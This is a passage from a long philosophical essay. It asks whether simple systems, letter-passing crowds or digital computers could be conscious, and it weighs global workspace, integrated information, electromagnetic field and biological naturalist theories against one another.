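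Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people sometimes notice a stimulus and sometimes miss it. In one, an arrow flashes and a second follows so quickly that people see only the second. They still respond faster to it if the hidden arrow pointed the same way, so their brains must have processed the hidden one. According to Doerig and colleagues, researchers have found that activity spreads further through the cortex when people do see a stimulus like the first arrow, as you would expect if the brain were broadcasting it.

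Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, try to state exactly which conditions are sufficient for consciousness if this theory is true, to find out whether AI agents built on language models could meet them. One of their methods is to imagine changing one feature of a conscious person and ask whether the person would still be conscious. For example, human working memory holds about seven items. If it held ten thousand, we would presumably be conscious of much more, so they conclude that a conscious system doesn't need such a small workspace. They arrive at four conditions and mention a network of five neurons that might come close to meeting them.

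Two of the neurons respond to different inputs, a third controls what enters the workspace, a fourth processes it, and a fifth moves a robot's limb. Five people can do the same by post. Dora gets letters from a robot's light sensor and Emil gets letters from its microphone. Each morning they both write to Farah, rating the strength of their signal from 0 to 5. Farah tells Goran which number was higher. Goran keeps a card that says "light" or "noise" and sends copies to Dora, Emil and Hana. Hana raises the robot's arm for a light and lowers it for a noise.

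To meet the conditions, they need two more rules. If the last card said "light", Dora adds 1 to her next number, and if it said "noise", Emil adds 1 to his. Goran changes the card only when Farah has named the same new winner two days in a row. Suppose the card says "light" and both signals have a strength of 2. Dora writes 3 and Emil writes 2, so the light still wins. A noise of 5 would beat it, and if the noise lasted another day, Goran would change the card, much as persistent shouting breaks someone's concentration.

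| Condition | How the five people do it | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Several modules work in parallel. | Dora and Emil assess their signals at the same time, and Hana controls the arm. | Yes, though each module does very little. |
| Their information competes to enter the workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace influence the result. | Farah passes on one of two reports. The strength of the signals matters, and so does Goran's last card. | Yes. |
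| The workspace maintains and manipulates the information, partly to keep it coherent. | The card never says two things at once and doesn't change with every day's post. | Barely. Goran keeps information but works nothing out from it. |
| The workspace broadcasts the result to enough of the modules. | Dora, Emil and Hana all get a copy. | Yes. |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a few more neurons might be enough to satisfy the conditions completely. A sixth person could do some of what Goran doesn't, perhaps by telling him to write "storm" on the card when the light and the noise have both been strong. Baars thought people need the workspace to combine ideas in this way, as when they understand the phrase "potato soup". But it is hard to believe that adding a sixth person would give the group a feeling it lacked with five.

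A supporter of the theory could object that Dora's numbers don't represent light, or that following one rule isn't processing. Either reply adds a fifth condition that someone would have to spell out. Doerig and colleagues see the same problem in larger systems. They say the immune system also has something like a workspace with broadcasting, and that the brain must contain billions of smaller networks with this structure, but the theory's supporters don't say that each of those has its own experience.

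Changing one feature at a time can't show that the four conditions are sufficient, because each test starts with a conscious person and leaves almost everything else about them unchanged. A person might stay conscious without a small workspace, or without rich perception, while a system that lacked all the supposedly optional features might feel nothing.

### Loops and self-monitoring

A feedback loop needs even fewer people. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that we see something consciously when signals begin to loop back within the visual cortex. Ann and Ben form a loop as soon as they answer each other's letters. Lamme accepts that small networks have a tiny amount of consciousness, so this example is consistent with his view.

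According to higher-order theories, you see a light consciously only if you also represent yourself as seeing it. Suppose Iris joins Goran's office and writes in a diary each evening, "We are detecting a light." If any record of the system's own state counts as a higher-order representation, the office meets this condition, and so does any computer program with one stage that reports on another. If the representation has to be a thought of the kind people have, the diary probably doesn't count. But then the theorist has to explain what makes something a thought, and whether dogs and babies have thoughts.

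The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a related suggestion in a comment on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Gowers thinks that a process that can interrupt a normally automatic one is in some sense reflecting on it, and that a system with more such layers is more conscious. An office could easily have many layers. Iris could stop Goran's letters, her manager could overrule Iris, and the manager's manager could overrule them both. An office of nine people might have more layers than a mouse, which suggests that what each layer does matters more than how many there are.

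Doerig and colleagues think attention schema theory may avoid the problem. On this theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and when people say they are conscious, they are describing what the model represents. The model has to represent what attention is as well as where it is directed, which probably takes a fairly complex system. But Goran's card would qualify if the model only had to record which signal is getting extra processing.

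### What the replies cost

Some theorists accept that small networks have a tiny amount of experience, but they then have to say how many experiences there are. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate three-neuron networks, each with its own experience. If someone connects them, there might be one experience, still two, or a new one for every loop between them. The same question arises within a brain, which contains an enormous number of small networks. The exclusion rule in integrated information theory provides an answer, but someone who says only that feedback produces experience has none.

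Doerig and colleagues add that any rule about which small networks are conscious must be arbitrary, because no experiment can compare a conscious small network with an unconscious one. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the claim that none of them is conscious. Herzog and colleagues conclude that these are networks "to which one would not like to assign consciousness", which only states a preference. Their argument counts against a theory only if you already share that preference, and the similar reaction to Block's crowd turned out to be weak evidence.

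Herzog and colleagues argue against requiring a conscious network to be bigger, using the example of a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbors. If three neurons in a row didn't feel anything, we wouldn't expect the longer row to either. Also requiring attention or intelligence wouldn't exclude many small systems. Another small group of neurons can direct a network's attention, and a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2.

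A more promising idea is that a conscious system has to do something small networks can't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider several possibilities, including thinking, acting as an agent, and having a point of view, in the sense of telling the changes you cause from those that happen around you. They think each of these three requirements would exclude very small networks but not the AI agents they have in mind. This favours their main argument, but someone would still have to say what thinking requires in a way that rules out a slightly larger office.

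Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, suggests a different condition, learning to see several things as parts of something new. On his account, if you notice redness, a loud sound and a car on your left, and you didn't expect any of them, your brain can immediately combine them into a new unit and begin to predict them together. He identifies the contents of consciousness with these new combinations. Goran's office learns nothing, so it would fail. But suppose a spare clerk has no duties until a bright light and a loud noise have surprised Dora and Emil together for several days. She then starts warning each of them whenever the other has a signal. The office has now formed a simple new combination, so a supporter of this condition would have to say how much learning is enough.

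A theory can be simple and still set a condition that no simple system meets. "A body massive enough to fuse hydrogen" is a short description of a star, but nothing small fits it, because fusion takes a great deal of pressure. This weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that, because simplicity is a virtue in a theory, a good functionalist theory is likely to have conditions that simple systems can meet. A theory of consciousness could have such a threshold without being arbitrary if somebody found an effect that only large or rich networks could produce and explained why experience depended on it, but nobody has done so yet.

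The remaining reply is that these theories were never meant to cover small networks. The experiment with the hidden arrow compares information a person notices with information the same person misses. In both conditions, the person is alive and awake and has a whole human brain. The result may show what makes a piece of information conscious in a creature that can be conscious, without showing what makes a creature conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this the within/between objection. They have some sympathy for it, but they ask what further feature all humans share that other systems would lack.

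That question matters to anyone who wants to apply the theory to AI systems, but a researcher doesn't need to answer it to limit a theory to the cases that support it. Limiting global workspace theory in this way fits the evidence best. But this is a serious limitation, because we then can't use the theory to judge whether Goran's office, the letter-passing crowd, an octopus or a machine is conscious. Herzog and colleagues take a similar position, saying that attention, feedback and complexity may each be part of a sufficient condition without being sufficient on their own.

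### A grid that outscores a brain

Integrated information theory can't easily be limited to human beings, because its supporters derive it from features they attribute to every possible experience. In his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson argued that the theory attributes more consciousness to some simple systems than to us, which he considered a worse problem than attributing a little to them.

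His main example works with three people. Each holds a number from 0 to 6, and every day they tell one another their numbers and work out new ones. If the numbers are x₁, x₂ and x₃, then person i's new number is the remainder when you divide this sum by 7:

x₁ + i·x₂ + i²·x₃

If they start with 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 6, 17 and 34, so the new numbers are 6, 3 and 6. Suppose you separate any one person from the other two. If you choose that person's number at random and keep the other two numbers fixed, there are seven equally likely results for the other two people, so the person's influence on them is log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits. The influence in the other direction is also about 2.8 bits. In the version of Φ that Aaronson used, the total is therefore about 5.6 bits whichever person you separate.

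With more people and a prime number larger than 7, Φ can reach half the information the system holds, after a small adjustment Aaronson made because the formula otherwise gave no definite answer. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thought existing computers could handle, Φ would be higher than any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only calculates the values of a polynomial, as a DVD player does when it corrects errors caused by scratches.

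Aaronson argues that Φ can be very high even if each part has only about three connections, provided that every group of parts is connected to a large number of others. Mathematicians call such a network an expander. The system therefore doesn't need everyone to write to everyone else, which no physical network of that size could manage. The system can also run in a loop, with each day's results becoming the next day's numbers, so defenders of the theory may not be able to dismiss the example for lacking feedback.

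Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page reply, which Aaronson posted and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander made of simple logic gates would be conscious. He went further and said the same of a flat square grid of XOR gates, each connected only to its neighbours. XOR gates follow the same rule as Ben.

A square grid of gates has a higher Φ than a row of the same gates because splitting it in half means cutting more links. A row of 10,000 gates can be halved by cutting one link between neighbours, while a square with 100 gates on each side requires 100 cuts. Φ therefore stays small in a row of any length, but in a square grid it grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that, according to the theory,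 a grid with ten times your Φ would have ten times the "amount" of consciousness you have.

Tononi's first defence is that common sense has often been wrong, as it was about the sun going round the earth. Aaronson replies that some judgements fix what we are talking about. If somebody invented a thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer. He thinks a theory that rates a grid as more conscious than a person must likewise be describing something other than consciousness. He made the point again in a 2019 talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, noting that we have no independent consciousness meter to check a theory against.

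The comparison with heat is only partly fair. We can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, but we can't directly observe whether a grid feels anything. We know our own experience directly, while our confidence that a wall has none depends on how different it is from us. Aaronson also lists as obvious that a room full of people has no consciousness beyond that of its members. That is plausible for an ordinary meeting, but extending it to people who reproduce a brain's processing by passing letters would assume an answer to the question that case is meant to test.

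Tononi says his theory should be judged by established facts, such as the finding that removing the cerebellum hardly changes a person's consciousness. Aaronson's better reply is that the cerebellum might have a separate experience that the person knows nothing about. If we may dismiss that idea as implausible, he asks, why can't we dismiss the conscious grid for the same reason? Tononi can answer that the theory predicts which parts of the brain contribute to the experience people report, and that the effect of removing the cerebellum supports this prediction. This seems right, but then the evidence doesn't show whether the grid is conscious, because the grid reports nothing.

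Tononi also tries to make the grid's consciousness believable. He says that when you look at a blank wall, you are aware of many locations, and of which ones are next to each other, above or below, near or far. He argues that something in your brain must account for these relations, and that a grid has the right causal structure to do so. Aaronson objects that a rope looks ordered too, with points to the left and right of one another, although the theory assigns almost no consciousness to a row of gates. Tononi could reply that we see the rope as a line within a two-dimensional scene. But even if a grid of neurons explains why a wall looks extended to a person, that grid is part of a conscious brain, and it doesn't follow that it would experience space on its own.

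The grid's score has also changed since 2014. Aaronson complained that the formula for Φ would not need new versions if the theory's principles determined it. Under the 2025 measure, the grid could be conscious only if its gates sometimes made mistakes, which is an odd requirement for consciousness. Aaronson hasn't proved that the grid feels nothing, but the exchange makes it hard to accept that integration is sufficient for consciousness when the only evidence for this comes from brains.

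### The smallest experiences

Tononi and Koch say that even some very simple systems may have some consciousness. According to Doerig and colleagues, supporters of integrated information theory accept that two neurons connected to each other would be enough. In the current version of the theory, even a single unit with a positive score, like one of the three in Albantakis and colleagues' example, would presumably have its own experience unless it scored higher together with a neighbour.

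Aaronson writes that Tononi also credits thermostats and photodiodes, which detect light, with a small amount of consciousness. But in later versions of Tononi's theory, a photodiode that only passes a signal forwards has a Φ of zero, so it would need some internal feedback to be conscious. A thermostat's only feedback loop may run through the room's air, which the heater warms and the sensor measures. Whether that loop counts depends on whether the air is part of the system.

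An experience with a Φ slightly above zero is still definitely an experience on this theory. The blog Conscious Entities (2014) compares Koch's view to a dimmer switch, which has a definite off position but many levels of brightness above it. Its author thinks consciousness might instead emerge without a sharp starting point, and compares it to being a novel. You can go from *Pride and Prejudice* through short stories and incoherent drafts to collections of recipes, pages of scribble, and finally the cracks in a wall, passing arguable cases but no single point where the novels stop.

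This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact minimum number of neurons, but it doesn't mean that everything on the list is a novel to some degree. The cracks in the wall aren't a novel at all. If consciousness fades out in the same way, Goran's office could be a borderline case, or it could be like the wall and not conscious at all. Degrees of consciousness are also different from degrees of confidence that something is conscious. Tononi and Koch observe that people become less sure about attributing experience as they move from talking adults to infants, other mammals and invertebrates. It may be reasonable to be half sure that a fish feels pain without believing that it feels half as much pain as a person.

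In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik argues that programs that learn from rewards and penalties, somewhat as animals do, have a very small but real ethical importance. If consciousness comes in degrees, such programs may have a little of it. If it is all or nothing, he thinks we should still allow a small chance that they have it. Each program would have a very slight experience in the first case, while in the second a few kinds of program might have vivid experiences and the rest none. Neither argument gives us a way to estimate how much experience these programs have or how likely they are to have any.

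Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin make a similar case about bodies in *Brains and Where Else?*. They argue that many of the features the main theories of consciousness rely on also occur outside brains, so living systems without brains deserve to be taken seriously as candidates for consciousness. When an unlikely system meets a theory's conditions, Rouleau and Levin take this as a reason to consider that the system might be conscious, whereas Herzog and colleagues take it as a sign that the theory is incomplete. To choose between these views, we would need evidence on whether the conditions are sufficient outside the brains in which researchers found them. Living tissue at least shares other things with a brain, such as cells and electrical activity, but Goran's office has only the pattern of its letters.

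## Do letters leave out something physical that a brain needs?

With a good enough rulebook, the letter-passing crowd can reproduce a brain's pattern of signals, including any effect that the brain's electric fields, rhythms, chemistry and living cells have on how its neurons fire. But if experience depends directly on one of these physical features, and not just on its effect on firing, the letters only describe that feature without reproducing it.

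### Sorting the objections

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. They disagree among themselves about which objections succeed, and they want to stop people from confusing one objection with another. They give each objection a level and a degree. The level is what the objection is about, which can be which outputs follow which inputs (level 1), the steps that lead from inputs to outputs (level 2), or the physical structure that carries out those steps (level 3). The degree is how much the objection rules out. If a degree 1 objection is correct, consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital system might still be conscious. If a degree 2 objection is correct, building a conscious digital system is very difficult in practice, and if a degree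 3 objection is correct, it is impossible.

The crowd's daily rounds of letters are a digital process, so the same objections apply to it.

| Objection | Level | Degree | What it would mean for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical time matters | 2 | 1 | The letters must keep the right timing, which they might do. |
| Experience depends on electromagnetic fields | 3 | 3 | Letters alone can never produce experience. |
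| Brain functions are too complex and intertwined to copy | 3 | 2 | A good enough copy is very unlikely. |
| Consciousness comes from the way living things organise themselves | 3 | 1 | Copying a brain's computation isn't what matters, but some crowds might still be conscious. |

Campero and colleagues point out that Block's nation of radio operators has no obvious place in this scheme. The thought experiment might show that no system engineered to compute could be conscious, or only that a system can't be conscious if the steps of its computation are too far apart in space or time.

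To establish a degree 3 objection, someone would have to show that experience is impossible without a particular physical feature, not just that the two occur together in brains.

### Experience in the brain's electromagnetic field

When a neuron fires, charged atoms called ions move through its membrane and create a small electromagnetic field. The fields of many neurons overlap, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the combined field. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) claims that this field, rather than the tissue that generates it, is the physical basis of consciousness.

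McFadden starts from the unity of experience. When you recognise an actress in a photograph, you see her eyes, nose and hair together, so he thinks the information about them must be physically together at one time. In computers and chains of neurons, it isn't. The output of an AND gate depends on both inputs, but a single digit can't contain both, and the inputs may already have changed by the time the output appears. He calls this kind of processing integration in time. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the letter-passing crowd, the University of Oxford posts someone an offer because application forms arrived and various people read them, but only a chain of causes connects these steps.

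He argues that a field integrates information in space because its value at each point depends on all the charges around it. He compares it to a television broadcast, which a thousand phones in different places can pick up.

But a phone decodes a programme from a signal that varies over time. At any one moment, the electric and magnetic fields at a point each have only a strength and a direction, and many different arrangements of charges would produce the same values, just as 3 + 2 and 4 + 1 both make 5. McFadden finds this same fault with the AND gate. He could reply that the whole field contains the information, but then the information is spread over different places, as it is in neurons.

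There is better evidence that the field affects how the brain works. A change of less than a thousandth of a volt across a neuron's membrane can alter the neuron's firing. Experimenters have also changed firing patterns in brain slices and whole animals by applying fields about as strong as the brain's own. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden's 2025 update of the theory, also cites a study of fruit flies. The study found that a channel in the membranes of taste neurons tunes their sensitivity to the fields of other neurons, and that the human version of the channel can replace the fly's.

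McFadden estimated that a single neuron's field extends about 80 micrometres and takes in at most about 200 other neurons. A strong field over a larger area requires many neurons to fire together, so he predicts that experience goes with synchronous firing. In one experiment he cites, monkeys had learned to pull a lever when a red dot disappeared. Firing in two early visual areas did not correlate with what the monkeys perceived, but variations in the local field, mostly at 9 to 30 cycles a second, did. The 2025 paper also describes research on working memory in which the neurons that encoded an item changed from trial to trial while the electric field stayed stable.

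These findings are correlations, and synchrony not only strengthens the field but also makes signals arrive together, which makes them more likely to push the next neuron over its threshold. McFadden answers that unconscious processing could use this second effect just as well, so it doesn't explain why synchrony goes with consciousness. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the field has experiences. A direct test would have to change the field while keeping every neuron's firing the same. The subject's report would then stay the same too, so it couldn't reveal whether the experience had changed.

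A strong field is also not sufficient for consciousness. During an epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire in step and produce a strong field, yet the seizure can disrupt consciousness. McFadden explains that such a field carries no information about the outside world. He excludes a toaster's field because it is too simple and can't communicate thoughts to anyone. He therefore treats a field as sufficient if it is complex enough and has the right effects, but he doesn't say how complex it must be.

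Letters could reproduce the field's effects on firing. On the estimates used for the crowd, each member has about 1,200 to 12,000 addresses to write to. Copying the effects of one neuron's field would add at most about 200 addresses, plus some rule for the weak combined influence of more distant neurons firing together. But if the field itself has the experience, these extra letters would only describe the field. McFadden accepts a similar consequence for computers and predicts that no computer that computes solely through matter will ever be conscious, however fast or complex it is.

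McFadden's theory may not exclude Block's original crowd, however, because its members communicate by radio, and radio waves are electromagnetic. Suppose each person has their own frequency, anyone who would have written to them transmits on it instead, and they respond to the total strength of the signal. The signals now add up in the field, as they do in McFadden's own design for an AND gate built from transmitters and a receiver. The field is complex, and it moves the robot's limbs. McFadden could object that signals on different frequencies stay separate, but he also says that a brain has only one electromagnetic field, whatever competing signals it contains. He would have to explain why the same isn't true of the crowd, or accept that it could feel pain if its members used radios but not if they used letters.

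McFadden also says that the universe has a single electromagnetic field, which raises the question of why experience is divided among separate people. In *Don’t forget the boundary problem!* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that any theory that explains how experience is unified must also explain where it stops. They ask why the boundary seems absolute, why a whole person has an experience but a cell or a choir apparently doesn't, why minds don't merge, and what connects one moment to the next.

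Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that lines of force in the brain's field sometimes close on themselves and enclose a pocket. While the pocket lasts, no energy in the same range of frequencies can cross its boundary. Each pocket would have its own experience. The pocket that matters to us might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds, with the brain's memory linking it to those before and after. They accept that there may be billions of other pockets, with very simple and short-lived experiences.

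If they are right, the members of the crowd are conscious because of pockets in their heads, but the crowd as a whole isn't, because no pocket encloses the exchange of letters. Nobody has yet shown that such pockets exist in a brain. The two researchers propose modelling the brain's field, searching the model for closed pockets, and disrupting them with carefully aimed pulses. They predict that this would make consciousness briefly disappear, whereas other disruptions would only change what the person was conscious of. That result would show that human experience depends on the pockets, but not that every such pocket has an experience.

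### Rhythms in a fly's brain

Godfrey-Smith also emphasises the brain's electrical activity, but he conjectures that experience depends on the combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems, and doesn't identify it with a field. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons, which is what the letters copy. Electrical activity also rises and falls rhythmically across large regions, partly because ions cross neurons' membranes in amounts too small to make the neurons fire.

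Some of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's research on fruit flies, which have about 200,000 neurons. In a 2003 study, van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape across a fly's field of view and recorded two responses in its brain, one in the beta range (20 to 30 cycles a second) and one slower. Only the beta response varied with the object's shape and with reward, and only the slower one varied with the lighting of the object against its background. In a sleep-like state, the beta response became much weaker while the slower one didn't. The beta rhythm therefore seemed to reflect attention to objects.

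In 2020, Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, both slower than the beta rhythm. When a fly attends to an object, its brain activity reflects that object's flicker rate, so researchers can tell which object has its attention. Flies usually prefer large objects, and in the control condition their brain activity mostly matched the large object's flicker. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, so that it associated the small object with reward. Afterwards, the fly was more likely to attend to the small object, and its beta rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker.

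Godfrey-Smith adds that such rhythms occur in animals with very different brains, and even in Hydra, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons. He also thinks they fit what experience is like. At any moment, sights, bodily sensations, mood and energy level combine into one overall way of feeling, with some things in focus and others in the background. You would expect this if experience depends on a large-scale pattern of activity that all the senses affect at once.

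But the fly experiments measure attention, and no fly can report whether it experiences anything. In the 2020 experiment, as Godfrey-Smith describes it, the researchers changed the value of the small object, which changed both the fly's attention and its beta rhythm. They didn't alter the rhythm directly, so it may help to produce attention or may only accompany it. The fit with human experience is suggestive, but the weather also responds to many influences at once, and we don't take that as evidence that it feels anything.

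Block raised a different doubt with Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights constantly expose us to flicker at various rates, which might affect our brain rhythms. If these rhythms matter so much to experience, Block asks, why don't we notice obvious effects? Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. The 2020 experiment may provide part of an answer, since the fly's beta rhythm followed the flicker of the object the fly was attending to, not every flicker in view. A lamp that nobody is paying attention to might therefore have little effect.

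The crowd could have real rhythms of its own, not just descriptions of rhythms. It takes a day to work through each millisecond of brain activity, so a beta cycle would last 33 to 50 days. If the rulebook covered small movements of ions as well as spikes, the members' running totals would rise and fall together, and the amount of post in a district would peak every five to seven weeks.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that an artificial system might be conscious without the brain's materials, but he thinks it would need to have diffuse, large-scale patterns like the brain's, not just model them. The letters don't provide such patterns because each one goes to a particular address. The crowd's builders could add a diffuse influence, such as a hum that everyone in the district could hear. The hum would grow louder as more people posted letters, and it would change how readily people wrote. On his view,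 this would make the crowd a better candidate for consciousness, though still a very unusual one.

Godfrey-Smith says in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* that what a system does depends on its physical make-up. He doesn't claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in consciousness. To rule out a conscious crowd, he therefore has to identify something relevant that brains do and the crowd doesn't. Campero and colleagues accordingly classify his objection as degree 2, meaning it would make a conscious digital system unlikely but not impossible.

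### Slow thoughts and late letters

A beta cycle carried out by letter lasts seven weeks instead of a twentieth of a second. Whether this slowness matters may depend on whether the whole system slows down equally or some parts run late relative to others.

A thought experiment about a time-lapse film supports Block's view that the time scale doesn't matter. Suppose someone filmed the crowd and its robot at one frame a day and played the film at a thousand frames a second. In the film, signals would pass between the members as fast as they do between neurons, and the robot would flinch and complain at an ordinary pace. If the robot seems more like someone in pain when we watch it speeded up, then our doubts came partly from its slowness, though the film doesn't show that the crowd feels pain.

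Dennett has argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't decide what to do before its surroundings change isn't intelligent in any practical sense. His argument is a good reason to think the crowd couldn't cope in our world, though it could cope in surroundings that changed as slowly as it works. But it would be very odd if whether the crowd felt anything depended on how fast its surroundings changed.

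The fly experiments don't support the claim that experience requires 20 to 30 cycles per second rather than 20 to 30 cycles per thousand days. They relate the beta rhythm to attention, reward and flicker, and in a slow copy with equally slow surroundings, all of these would slow down along with the rhythm.

Campero and colleagues quote some harder questions from Shiller. If someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it a thousand years later, does the experience last a thousand years, or does the subject feel nothing in between? If each step of a computation takes a thousand years, does the experience come and go?

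These questions become easier if we distinguish how long a process takes from how long the resulting experience seems to last. People judge how much time has passed using processes in their brains. If somebody slows or pauses every process in a copy, the ones that keep track of time slow or stop too, so the copy will still judge that the experience lasted one second. For a similar reason, a patient waking from a general anaesthetic may feel that no time has passed. During a pause, nothing happens that could make up an experience, so a functionalist's best answer is that the subject feels nothing and doesn't notice the gap. No single step contains an experience, just as no single frame of a film contains a movement, so the experience doesn't come and go even if each step takes a thousand years.

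If a single clerk takes a thousand years to compute one second of experience, that second is spread over the thousand years. Half of a twinge of toothache could occur in the year 1500 and the other half in 2500. This is hard to imagine but not contradictory. Two people can play a single game of chess by post even if one of them takes years over a move. A critic can reply that the rules of chess make the moves a single game, but no rule can make two events part of a single experience. But any theory has to explain what connects the parts of an experience, including one that lasts a second in an ordinary brain.

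Uneven delays are more serious because they can change what the system does. Campero and colleagues mention smell as a case where the exact timing of spikes may matter as well as their rate. A letter that arrives three days late represents a spike that is three milliseconds late, which may keep the recipient from reaching the threshold. With only one delivery a day, the crowd also can't distinguish spikes half a millisecond apart. The organisers could address the first problem by holding each day's letters until they had all arrived, and the second by using ten rounds of post for each millisecond. Small errors needn't matter, since no copy is exact, but a badly run postal service could make the crowd behave differently from the brain.

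In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth points out that Turing's kind of computation depends only on the order of the steps, not their timing. A functionalist who thinks timing matters therefore needs a richer idea of computation, in which a mistimed answer counts as wrong. Campero and colleagues think this richer idea departs from some definitions of computational functionalism but keeps to its spirit, so they give the objection from physical time a degree of only 1.

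Relative timing is a bigger problem for the single clerk. When two neurons fire together, two members of the crowd post letters on the same day, but the clerk has to write down the results one at a time. At one addition a second, one millisecond of brain activity takes him more than 300 years even on the low estimate, so the two entries might be centuries apart. His ledger records that the neurons fired together, and he accounts for this in his sums. If synchrony matters only because of its effect on other neurons, he has left nothing out. But the clerk's system can't be conscious if experience requires events that actually happen at the same time, as McFadden believes.

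### Electrical and chemical signals

Block has suggested that experience may depend on how brains combine electricity and chemistry. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar quotes a comment Block made in 2022, after a Google engineer said that a chatbot was sentient. Block pointed out that in the only systems we are sure are conscious, electrical signals turn into chemical ones and back again. An electrical pulse makes a neuron release chemicals at a synapse, which can start a new pulse in the next neuron. "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant," Block added.

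According to Pelczar, Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness apart from what it enables neurons to do. If that is right, even a crowd that copied everything neurons do might feel nothing. Pelczar distinguishes this view from Cao's point that other materials may be unable to do everything neurons do.

Godfrey-Smith suggests a practical reason why brains use both electrical and chemical signals. A brain that only released chemicals, without sending them to particular cells, would probably be too slow for a complicated animal. One that used only direct electrical connections would be fast, but learning might be difficult because such connections are hard to adjust. Chemical synapses solve this problem, so complex brains may almost inevitably use both kinds of signal. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think this refutes Block, since any feature of the brain must have some evolutionary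 explanation. He objects that Block hasn't explained what switching between electricity and chemistry has to do with experience.

Block is right that every system we know to be conscious signals in this way. But those systems are all animals that inherited much of their chemistry from common ancestors, so they share many other features too, and experience may not require this one.

The crowd also switches between two kinds of signal. A number arrives on paper, becomes part of a running total in someone's head, and may lead to another number on paper. This is enough if experience only requires signals to change back and forth between two forms. But if experience requires electrical pulses and neurotransmitters, the crowd has them only inside its members' brains, not in the links between members. Block's suggestion leaves open which one experience requires.

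### Does the system have to be alive?

Seth thinks that only living systems can be conscious, though some living systems may not be. He calls this view "biological naturalism".

Seth starts with the idea that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Our perceptions are the brain's best guesses about what caused those signals. Some predictions are about the body itself, such as its blood pressure, and serve mainly to keep the body alive. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while the things we see have shapes and positions.

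Each cell also works to stay alive. A neuron constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains its boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than another factory. Some of a neuron's spikes may protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals. Seth therefore agrees with Cao that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of.

He also argues from the brain's low energy use. The same software can run on many computers, but only with constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains are so efficient that he thinks their computations, if they compute at all, probably can't be separated from the tissue that carries them out. In the crowd, by contrast, a new member can take over an old member's rulebook and continue the same computation. But this argument is about how brains compute, and it doesn't show that a less efficient copy would feel nothing.

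Seth mentions measurements that could help settle how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be. They test whether information about a system's smallest parts improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. If adding chemical details to the state of each neuron didn't improve predictions of a brain's activity, a rulebook could leave the chemistry out. If it did, the letters would have to include it. The test would show what affects the brain's activity, but not whether copying that activity is enough for experience.

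Seth doesn't claim to have disproved computational functionalism. A critic can accept nearly everything he says about brains and still doubt that experience requires life. His account may explain why our experiences have so much to do with the body's survival, but it doesn't follow that nonliving systems have none. Functionalists can also point out that a robot might regulate itself by keeping its battery charged and its motors cool. On Seth's view, this differs from life because the robot's parts don't maintain themselves. The critic will ask why that difference matters, since the fact that neurons maintain themselves doesn't show that experience depends on it. Pelczar disagrees with Seth even more, arguing that any system with the same relations between inputs and outputs as your brain would have the same experiences as you, whatever happened inside it.

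The crowd is a difficult case for biological naturalism because all its working parts are alive. Suppose its members also grow their own food, bring up their successors, and keep outsiders away. The crowd then replaces its own parts and maintains its own boundary, which is roughly what Seth means by saying that a cell produces itself. Posting letters would still not help the members survive, whereas some spikes may help neurons survive. The organisers could change this by giving members food for each letter they posted, but it is hard to believe that this could make the crowd feel pain. A biological naturalist who agrees needs to explain what kind of connection between signalling and survival would be enough for experience.

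Evan Thompson goes further than Seth. According to Campero and colleagues, he thinks that the ability of living things to produce themselves is sufficient for consciousness. On that view, a single bacterium has experiences, and a crowd that sustained itself might have them too. But the crowd's experiences would come from how it sustained itself, so it would not have a toothache just because it copied the signals of a brain that had one.

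## Could groups that already exchange messages be conscious?

The argument for the letter-passing crowd doesn't cover people who write to one another about rent, family and politics. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that one such group, the United States, may be conscious anyway. The country, considered as a single scattered thing with people among its parts, would then have a stream of experience in addition to those of its members.

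Schwitzgebel's claim is conditional on materialism, which, as he uses the word, implies that you are conscious because the matter you consist of is organised in the right way. Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of aliens who behaved much as we do but had very different bodies. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who accepts both views has no principled way to deny that the United States is conscious.

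### Roving squids and mammoths full of insects

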